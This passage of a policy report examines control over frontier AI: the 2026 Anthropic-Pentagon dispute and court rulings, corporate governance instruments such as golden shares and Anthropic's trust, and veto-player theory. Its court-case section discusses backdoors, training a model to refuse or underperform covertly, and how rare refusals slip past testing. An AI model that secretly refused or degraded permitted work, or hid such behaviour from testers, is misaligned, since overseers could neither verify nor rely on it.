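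Nichols would therefore certify agents for particular missions, as armed forces certify units, and test them again after any retraining. The Korean transfer shows that such testing can fall behind changing conditions. The allies took seven years to get from the first stage of verification to an assessment of the second, while the threat changed. A supplier can replace a model several times in that period, and a commander would learn little about the new version from a certificate for the old one.

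Nichols mainly recommends that units run models whose weights they control. Agents on a vendor's servers, he writes, "answer to units and to vendors, but only one can be the commander". A vendor could not cut off a unit that had the weights, but the unit would take on training work that the services normally do, and Nichols accepts that it would need technical officers to certify the results.

His practical evidence comes from agents he runs as a hobby, on six graphics cards and some small computers in his basement, to find underpriced AI hardware. He acknowledges that this does not carry over directly to war and that nobody audits him. The agents use Alibaba's Qwen. He has the weights and can alter them, but Alibaba's engineers chose the original training, and he cannot be sure of finding everything they put in. He recommends that the armed forces use foreign models only on missions where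 a single failure would be survivable.

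## What happened when Anthropic and the Pentagon both claimed a say over one model?

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on the military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one declaration on 27 August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September.

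Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the facts, most of which the two sides agreed on.

### Claude in classified systems

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a company that sells data software to governments. That date comes from an earlier order by Judge Lin, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Pentagon security officials gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

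The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software can only record a risk score for each request, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions. If an agency had used Claude Gov to watch American citizens, Anthropic could have objected only after hearing about it from someone else.

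### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to replace the restrictions with a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

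Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to obey the law was not enough, because AI makes things possible that existing law does not address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy more location records than its analysts could ever read and have a model go through them all.

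In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence.

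Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He barred every military contractor from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the transition.

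On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations under two procurement laws, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defence secretary keep a risky supplier out of national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets federal agencies exclude suppliers and subcontractors for similar reasons. The Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

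### Authority and reliability

Judge Lin opened her March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* by describing the two positions. Anthropic wanted the government to agree not to use Claude for two purposes because it believed Claude was not ready for them. The Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools.

The Pentagon made two arguments. The first was that authority over the armed forces belongs to the president and the officials he appoints, within legal limits set by Congress and the courts. In a four-page memo that served as the basis for the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic was trying "to grant itself an operational veto" by adding limits of its own. In a later declaration, he said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to cross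 a red line.

Michael also questioned reliability, arguing that a supplier that disagreed with an operation might disable the model or change its behaviour while soldiers depended on it. He cited an unnamed Anthropic executive who, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

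Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the government's argument more moderately. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a vendor that supplies something essential and "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A commander who relies on such a vendor has to plan for its possible objections as well as the enemy's actions.

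Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. But it claimed the right to decide what it would sell and on what terms, as manufacturers do when they state what a product is fit for. This argument suits the limit on autonomous weapons, because Anthropic feared that Claude would fail in them. It suits the surveillance limit less well, because Anthropic also worried about what a government could do with a model that worked. That worry is a judgement about policy, and the Pentagon had some reason to ask why a supplier should make it.

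The argument over reliability depended partly on a factual question, which was whether Anthropic could do anything to a model it had already delivered.

### What Anthropic could reach

Michael's memo raised the possibility of "backdoors", hidden ways into the model that would let Anthropic disable or alter it during a war. Two Anthropic executives replied in sworn statements that the company's role ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. According to the statements, Anthropic cannot then enter, change or shut down the model, or read the Pentagon's requests. The delivered model stays unchanged until somebody replaces it. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model before it is installed, and Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests.

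The government offered no evidence that Anthropic could access Claude after deployment. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that access after deployment was "not DoW's true concern". Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic undisputedly had no such access, and she recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

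The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic could secretly train a new version, before delivery, to refuse certain work or do it badly. Lawfare reports that the government's case relied partly on a fear of undisclosed guardrails built into the product. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of task it intends to use it for and decides when to install a new one. In this report's terms, the Pentagon had a veto over updates.

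Testing catches frequent failures more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a model refuses one legitimate request in 10,000, at random. A test of 1,000 requests would miss the problem about nine times in ten, and testers would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model refuses only in circumstances that the testers don't think to include, more requests of the same kind won't help. These limits apply to every supplier's model, and the government offered no evidence that Anthropic had hidden anything in Claude.

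### San Francisco: retaliation

Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on the merits on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's memo said that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's terms had included the two prohibitions for two years, during which officials had praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work.

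She also thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Three days before the designation was announced, Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have treated the company as essential. Michael was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic the day after Hegseth signed the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model at the time.

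Judge Lin held that the designation under Section 3252 was itself unlawful. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. The Pentagon's rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it. The law requires officials to consider milder measures, and nothing in the record showed that they had.

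The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude, so Anthropic won the right to compete for government work but was not guaranteed a contract.

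### Washington: training is enough

Anthropic had to challenge the FASCSA designation directly in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during an active conflict.

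On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because the case involved national security.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor, but the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably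 worry that a defence system supported by Claude might not engage as expected. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

This can be reconciled with Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means, because the two judges were looking at different stages. Anthropic has no control over a copy once it is delivered, but it can build refusals into the model beforehand. Those refusals then work without anyone at Anthropic knowing that a soldier has triggered one.

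The majority's evidence that this might happen was thin. The judges relied on occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests, including researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Lin described an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in her record suggested that the agency was unhappy with the result. The majority also relied on the disagreement over an overseas operation. According to Steptoe, the majority accepted that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms, whereas Judge Lin found that the record did not explain what the executive had questioned.

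| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Do training and updates justify the designation? | No, since the Pentagon tests each model and decides when to install it | Yes, even though Anthropic has no access after delivery |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
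| Did the missing steps matter? | Yes | No, they were harmless |
| Result | The designation falls, and the Pentagon may still choose another supplier | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the majority distinguished Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252 rather than rejecting it. FASCSA covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the last phrase also implies malice because it follows a list of hostile acts. The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", a definition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

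The courts disagreed more directly about motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but found that the failed negotiation was the cause. The timing can't settle this, because Amodei refused the contract term and criticised the government in the same public statement. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, since he had threatened the designation specifically if Anthropic refused the term. Judge Lin's view is supported by the complaints about the press in Michael's memo and by the breadth of the first orders, which covered civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business, though the appeals court was reviewing only the narrower designation.

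### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress wrote FASCSA to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. According to MeriTalk, she wrote that the majority's reading leaves a contractor with this choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

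Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers how far the majority's reading might extend. A logistics company might refuse to send staff into a war zone without enough protection, or a cloud company might warn that it will close an account if the government doesn't pay. Either could affect a military operation without intending harm. The majority's answer would presumably depend on whether the company could "manipulate" something in the legal sense, which is a broad test for a software supplier.

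Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to any government contractor, and had overlooked both the missing procedure and the evidence of retaliation. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance.

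By 20 November, the D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive. Petitions for rehearing usually fail, but a dissent and a conflicting judgment in California improve Anthropic's chances.

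Judge Lin's permanent order still blocks one of the two designations. The FASCSA designation stands for now, but its practical reach is uncertain. Steptoe reported in October that the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it would need to do to apply the exclusion broadly. According to Mondaq, contractors have no general duty to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

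### Custody without control of the training

The Pentagon and its contractors ran Claude Gov on systems that Anthropic could not access, and they chose what to ask it. In the earlier hypothetical cases, this arrangement would have protected a user from a supplier that wanted to cut off access. Officials were still dissatisfied, because Anthropic's engineers had decided how the model would respond before the Pentagon received it.

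Buying from a different company only partly solves that problem, because any developer can train a model to refuse military work, whatever it has promised in a contract. A supplier's stated intentions are useful evidence, and Anthropic had said plainly that there was work it did not want Claude to do. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" gives the Pentagon a better promise and probably less reason to expect a refusal, but the Pentagon still can't check by reading the weights. A military that wanted more than a promise would have to train its own model or fine-tune one whose weights it had.

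Anthropic's terms could not physically stop the Pentagon from using Claude for the two prohibited purposes, although Hegseth called the company's position a veto. In Hohfeld's language, the Pentagon had a duty not to use Claude in those ways. Anthropic could have gained a real veto by training the model to refuse, but the courts' records contain no example of Claude Gov refusing either use.

Anthropic's refusal was expensive. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from military contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked what the designation meant for them. These figures are Anthropic's own, from a lawsuit in which large losses helped its case, and Judge Lin's March order prevented much of the damage. Refusing gave Anthropic no control over the copies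 already in use. It could not recall them or see whether the Pentagon was following the two prohibitions during the phase-out.

Anthropic's remaining bargaining power came from models that the government did not yet have. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos around mid-April. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk the month before.

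## What can golden shares, purpose trusts and special voting rights block?

Golden shares, purpose trusts and founders' shares give someone a say in a company that doesn't depend on how much money they have in it. With the right kind of share in Anthropic, the Pentagon officials who tried to change its terms from outside could have tried from inside the company. Governments have used golden shares to protect airports, steelworks and arms makers, while American AI companies have mostly chosen trusts, foundations and founders' shares.

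An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on a company's profits and a vote. Shareholders in Delaware companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI elect directors and approve a few large decisions, such as a merger or a change to the charter (the company's founding document). The directors choose the chief executive, who runs the business. A charter can also create shares that carry only the claim on profits or only the vote. The holder of a special voting share usually gets the right to appoint directors, to veto listed decisions, or to veto changes to the charter.

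At an AI company, the decisions most worth blocking are a sale of the company, the release of a new model, a change to the rules on how customers may use it, and the transfer of its weights to somebody else.

### The president's share in U.S. Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel bid for U.S. Steel in December 2023, and the Biden administration blocked the purchase on national security grounds. The Daily Upside's *US Flexes Golden Share in Nippon Merger with US Steel* reports that the purchase went ahead after Nippon promised billions in investment and the Trump administration secured a golden share, a single class G preferred share, for the US government. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), golden shares are rare in the United States, and this one lets the government appoint and remove one independent director and block certain decisions.

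U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, send production or jobs abroad, shut factories or reincorporate overseas, according to a list from Commerce Secretary Lutnick that Fortune (2025) reported. Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) adds that, without consent, the company can't close its Granite City plant in Illinois before the end of 2027, cut basic pay before the end of 2030, delay $10.8 billion of promised investment or buy certain competitors.

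The charter names Donald Trump and requires written consent from him, or from someone he designates, while he is president. After that, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to S&P Global. David McCall, the president of the steelworkers' union, said Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation".

In a published letter, Trump appointed a director and designated William Kimmitt, a senior Commerce Department official, to exercise some of the share's powers for him. The veto also seems to work as a threat. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at Granite City. Press reports at the time said Lutnick had warned the company that Trump would use the share.

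### British airports and the EU court

Britain made golden shares common. From 1982 Margaret Thatcher's government sold state companies to the public but often kept one special share with a face value of £1. The company then needed a minister's consent to change certain clauses in its articles, the British equivalent of a charter. A typical clause stopped any one investor from holding more than 15% of the votes.

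Ministers rarely used these shares to stop a sale. When BP bid for the oil company Britoil in 1987, the government threatened to use its share, then accepted the takeover in return for assurances about the Scottish business. In 1989 it gave up its share in Jaguar early so that Ford could buy the carmaker. The government still has a golden share in the arms maker BAE Systems, whose articles of association limit any foreign investor to 15% of the votes and require a British chief executive.

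The European Commission took several governments to the EU's Court of Justice, arguing that golden shares deterred investors from other member states. The court ruled against Portugal and France in 2002. In May 2003 it ruled against Spain, and against Britain over BAA, the owner of Heathrow airport. British ministers could veto the sale of certain BAA airports, and BAA's articles had the usual 15% limit on any one holding of voting shares. Britain argued that these were ordinary company rules which any investor could read before buying. The court held that the rules gave the state powers it would not have had under normal company law, and that they restricted the free movement of capital. Three years later the Spanish company Ferrovial led a takeover of BAA.

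Belgium won its case over its golden shares in two gas companies. The shares let a minister object to the sale of important pipelines, but only within a fixed period and for stated reasons connected with the country's energy supply, and the companies could challenge an objection in court. France lost its case over a similar power at the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, which ministers could use without precise criteria. The court therefore objected more to open-ended vetoes than to vetoes as such, and would probably have rejected a clause requiring one named man's consent.

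EU law doesn't restrict the golden share in U.S. Steel, but it would restrict an EU government that wanted one in an AI company. The EU treaties let member states protect their essential security interests in arms production, which helps explain why the golden share in BAE was safe. That exemption may not cover a general-purpose chatbot, which isn't obviously a weapon. If the French government held a golden share in Mistral, it would do better to copy Belgium and specify the danger that justifies a veto, the deadline for using it and the court that can review it.

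### One per cent of a Chinese subsidiary

China has a similar instrument, which officials call a special management share. Typically a state fund buys about 1% of the subsidiary that holds a technology company's Chinese licences and gets a seat on its board. In April 2021 a firm backed by the Chinese internet regulator bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the Doubao assistant. The firm reportedly paid 2 million yuan, about $300,000, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. Weibo, a social network, had sold a similar stake the year before, and a state fund bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in early 2023.

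A single director on a board of three cannot win a vote alone, but he can read the board's papers and object before a decision is final. According to press accounts of ByteDance's arrangement, the director also had a say over content on its Chinese platforms. It is hard to judge how much the share adds to the state's power, because Chinese regulators could already punish the company without owning any of it.

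The share also applies only to the subsidiary that issued it. ByteDance told American critics that the stake did not affect TikTok. Such a director's influence over an AI model, if any, would depend on which subsidiary trains the model and stores its weights. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* notes that American lawmakers proposed barring any company with a "Chinese golden share" from US stock exchanges, and describes it as odd that the United States then created a golden share of its own.

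### Five kinds of share in Anthropic

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The offering price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting options and other shares not yet issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors could buy only one of its five classes of share. The cover page of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, describes the rights of each class.

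| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors |
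| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes the other four directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Limited matters only |

The Class F share is an extreme version of dual-class stock, which lets founders sell most of a company and keep most of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 41% of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Dual-class technology companies beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors may accept weak voting rights more readily in companies they already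 expect to do well, so this difference doesn't show that extra votes make founders better managers.

The seven founders together hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is around 9% of the company, counting shares not yet issued, and was worth about $141 billion at the offer price. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake. If all seven do, they will hold about 2% of the company, and the Class F share will still carry 50.1% of the votes.

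Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them are enough to decide. If there is no majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 70% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 70% of the Class F votes also count in favour and the proposal passes. The share lapses once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days. If only three were left, two of them could therefore outvote every other shareholder.

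Amazon and Google each have a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion but no ordinary votes. They can influence the company in other ways because they also supply its computing power. Anthropic plans to spend $110 billion with Amazon's cloud division and $111 billion with Google's.

### The trust that chooses Anthropic's majority

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. A purpose trust has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries who can sue a trustee for wasting their money, so someone else must have the power to hold its trustees to that aim. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who balance the public's interests with the shareholders'. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the Class T stock originally let the trustees elect a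 gradually increasing number of directors. The trustees now elect four of the seven directors.

The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. In October 2026 there were four trustees and one vacancy. The chair was Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, the head of the think tank CNAS, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

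The trustees' power over Claude is indirect. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They can't order or block a model's release. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they also can't dismiss the chief executive, but they can replace directors until a majority is willing to do so.

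The majority held by the Trust's directors also depends on keeping their seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported in early October that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant. That left the Trust with three of six directors. The charter at that time let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei could have outvoted the Trust's directors if the other two had sided with him.

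The Class T share has no expiry date, but shareholders may be able to take away the Trust's power. Under the charter in force before the listing, they could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only with the Trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. The trust agreement is private, but loops presumes that it lets a large enough majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. In 2023, Anthropic described a similar "failsafe" that let a supermajority change the Trust without the trustees' agreement.

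The listing changed who could form such a majority. According to thezvi, the founders can now overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Wealthy outsiders would find it very hard to remove the Trust. The Trust offers much less protection if the founders and employees agree with each other, which they might in a commercial race.

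Anthropic also planned for the Class T share passing to someone with no commitment to its mission. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. When the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to the same report, so that a hostile buyer can't replace all the directors at once.

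### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and had to persuade the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its restructuring in October 2025. They agreed not to object in return for written commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT, and can remove them. The company's mission must remain identical to the nonprofit's (Delaware News, 2025).

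The Foundation held 26% of the company at the restructuring, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27% but couldn't choose any directors. The Foundation's power comes from a special class of stock called Class N, unlike Anthropic's Class N, which has no votes. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025) guarantees the Foundation's control only while it holds OpenAI's Class N stock.

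Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation can intervene in a product decision. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan, counts 20 concessions in the agreements. One requires the Foundation's approval for the company's safety and security decisions and lets the Foundation block the release of a new model. Another requires the company's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they make such decisions. The campaigners still think the outcome contradicts OpenAI's charitable purpose, but they call it a substantial improvement.

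Most of the people who hold this veto also sit on the board it is meant to check. At the restructuring, every Foundation director joined the company's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board without a vote. A second director was due to leave the company's board within a year. If the company's board approved a risky model, most of the same people would have to reverse their own decision at the Foundation to block it. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid fragmented governance. It was due to report on its progress after a year, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) was still waiting for that first report.

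In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, but they had no way to make the staff work for the one they appointed.

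### Should the government own part of an AI company?

In 2026, American politicians began to argue for taking a share of AI companies as well as regulating them. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu 2026), a Lawfare article, describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would claim half of every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, from developers to chip makers. A fund would pay every American a yearly sum. A few weeks later, Altman met Trump administration officials to propose another form of public stake.

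Wu compares such mechanisms by asking which of them redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. A mechanism can do one without the other. In August 2025 the US government took almost 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. It accepted no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so it gained a financial stake with little control. The government's golden share in U.S. Steel carries a long list of vetoes but no significant claim on the profits.

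The main argument for a large public stake is financial. If AI replaces many workers, income will move from wages to the owners of AI companies, and a fund would return some of it to everyone. Officials wouldn't have to predict which companies will succeed, because the fund would own part of all the important ones. But the payments could be small for a long time. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, and half of that would be about $1.40 per American. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million. Most of the fund's value would be in shares, which it would have to sell before anyone could spend the money.

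A stake in ordinary shares would give a government less oversight than its size suggests. A government that bought every Class A share in Anthropic would have 49.9% of the general vote, and the founders could still outvote it. Congress could override the company's charter by law, but the government's control would then come from the law rather than the shares. Companies would almost certainly sue as well, since the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and half of Anthropic was worth about $550 billion at the offer price.

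Ownership might also make the government a worse regulator. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 cost Anthropic sales, and a government that owned half the company would have borne half the loss. Officials might hesitate to give the next such order, or might favour the companies in the fund over new competitors. A golden share avoids this conflict because it pays its holder nothing, but McCall's complaint about U.S. Steel would apply more strongly to a company whose product answers questions about politics.

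### Four decisions at an AI company

The table applies each instrument's existing terms to an AI company.

| Holder | Sale of the company | Release of a model | Change of use policy | Transfer of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government with U.S. Steel's terms | Can stop a move abroad | No | No | Doubtful, since a copy moves no jobs |
| Government with BAE's terms | Can stop a foreign investor from passing 15% | No | No | No |
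| State fund with ByteDance's terms | One vote in three, in one subsidiary | The same | The same, with a reported say over content | The same |
| Anthropic's founders, through Class F | Yes | No | No | Only if it amounts to selling most of the business |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Through its directors | Through its directors | Through its directors | Through its directors |
| OpenAI Foundation | Through its directors | Yes, on safety or security grounds | Only as a safety or security decision | Only as a safety or security decision |
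| Government with half the ordinary shares | Possibly, unless founders have the votes | No | No | No |

Nearly all of these instruments can affect a sale, because company law already requires directors and usually shareholders to approve one. Only the OpenAI Foundation has an explicit veto over a model's release. Anthropic's founders can also stop a release, but they do so as managers, and a founder who left the company would lose that power but keep a vote on the Class F share.

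None of the listed vetoes fits a transfer of weights. The drafters of the U.S. Steel terms wanted to stop production from moving abroad. Moving a steelworks to Japan would remove it from Illinois, but an AI company could put a copy of its model in Abu Dhabi and keep running it in Virginia with the same staff. A golden share for an AI company would need its own clause, such as a ban on storing readable weights outside named data centres without consent. The holder would also need inspectors, because copying a file, unlike closing a steelworks, leaves nothing visibly missing. If the company broke the clause, a court could cancel the contract but might not be able to recover the copy.

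Use policies are even harder to subject to a veto, because companies revise them often and in small steps. A holder who had to approve every change would soon be doing the managers' work, and one who approved only major changes would have to define "major" in advance. In 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace a long list of restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses."

Votes also take time, during which the model keeps running. If the Trust's trustees learned on a Friday that customers were using Claude for something dangerous, they could advise the company to stop. If the managers refused, the trustees would have to remove directors, elect new ones and wait for the board to meet and instruct engineers to change the system. A cloud host could close the customers' accounts that afternoon. Where a customer already has its own copy, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, even a board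 that agreed unanimously with the trustees could not switch that copy off.

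## What follows when many actors can block a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. The developer's board can withhold or withdraw such a model, but so can several outside parties, including the company's cloud host and home government. Political scientists have a theory of what happens when a change needs several parties' agreement, and property lawyers have a related theory about resources whose use many people can block.

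### What every party will accept

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, compares governments as different as those of the United States and Britain by counting their veto players, the individuals or groups who must agree before a policy can change. The American president is one, and so is each party that a coalition government needs for its majority. Tsebelis uses "winset" to mean the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo, the policy already in force. If the winset is empty, the policy stays as it is.

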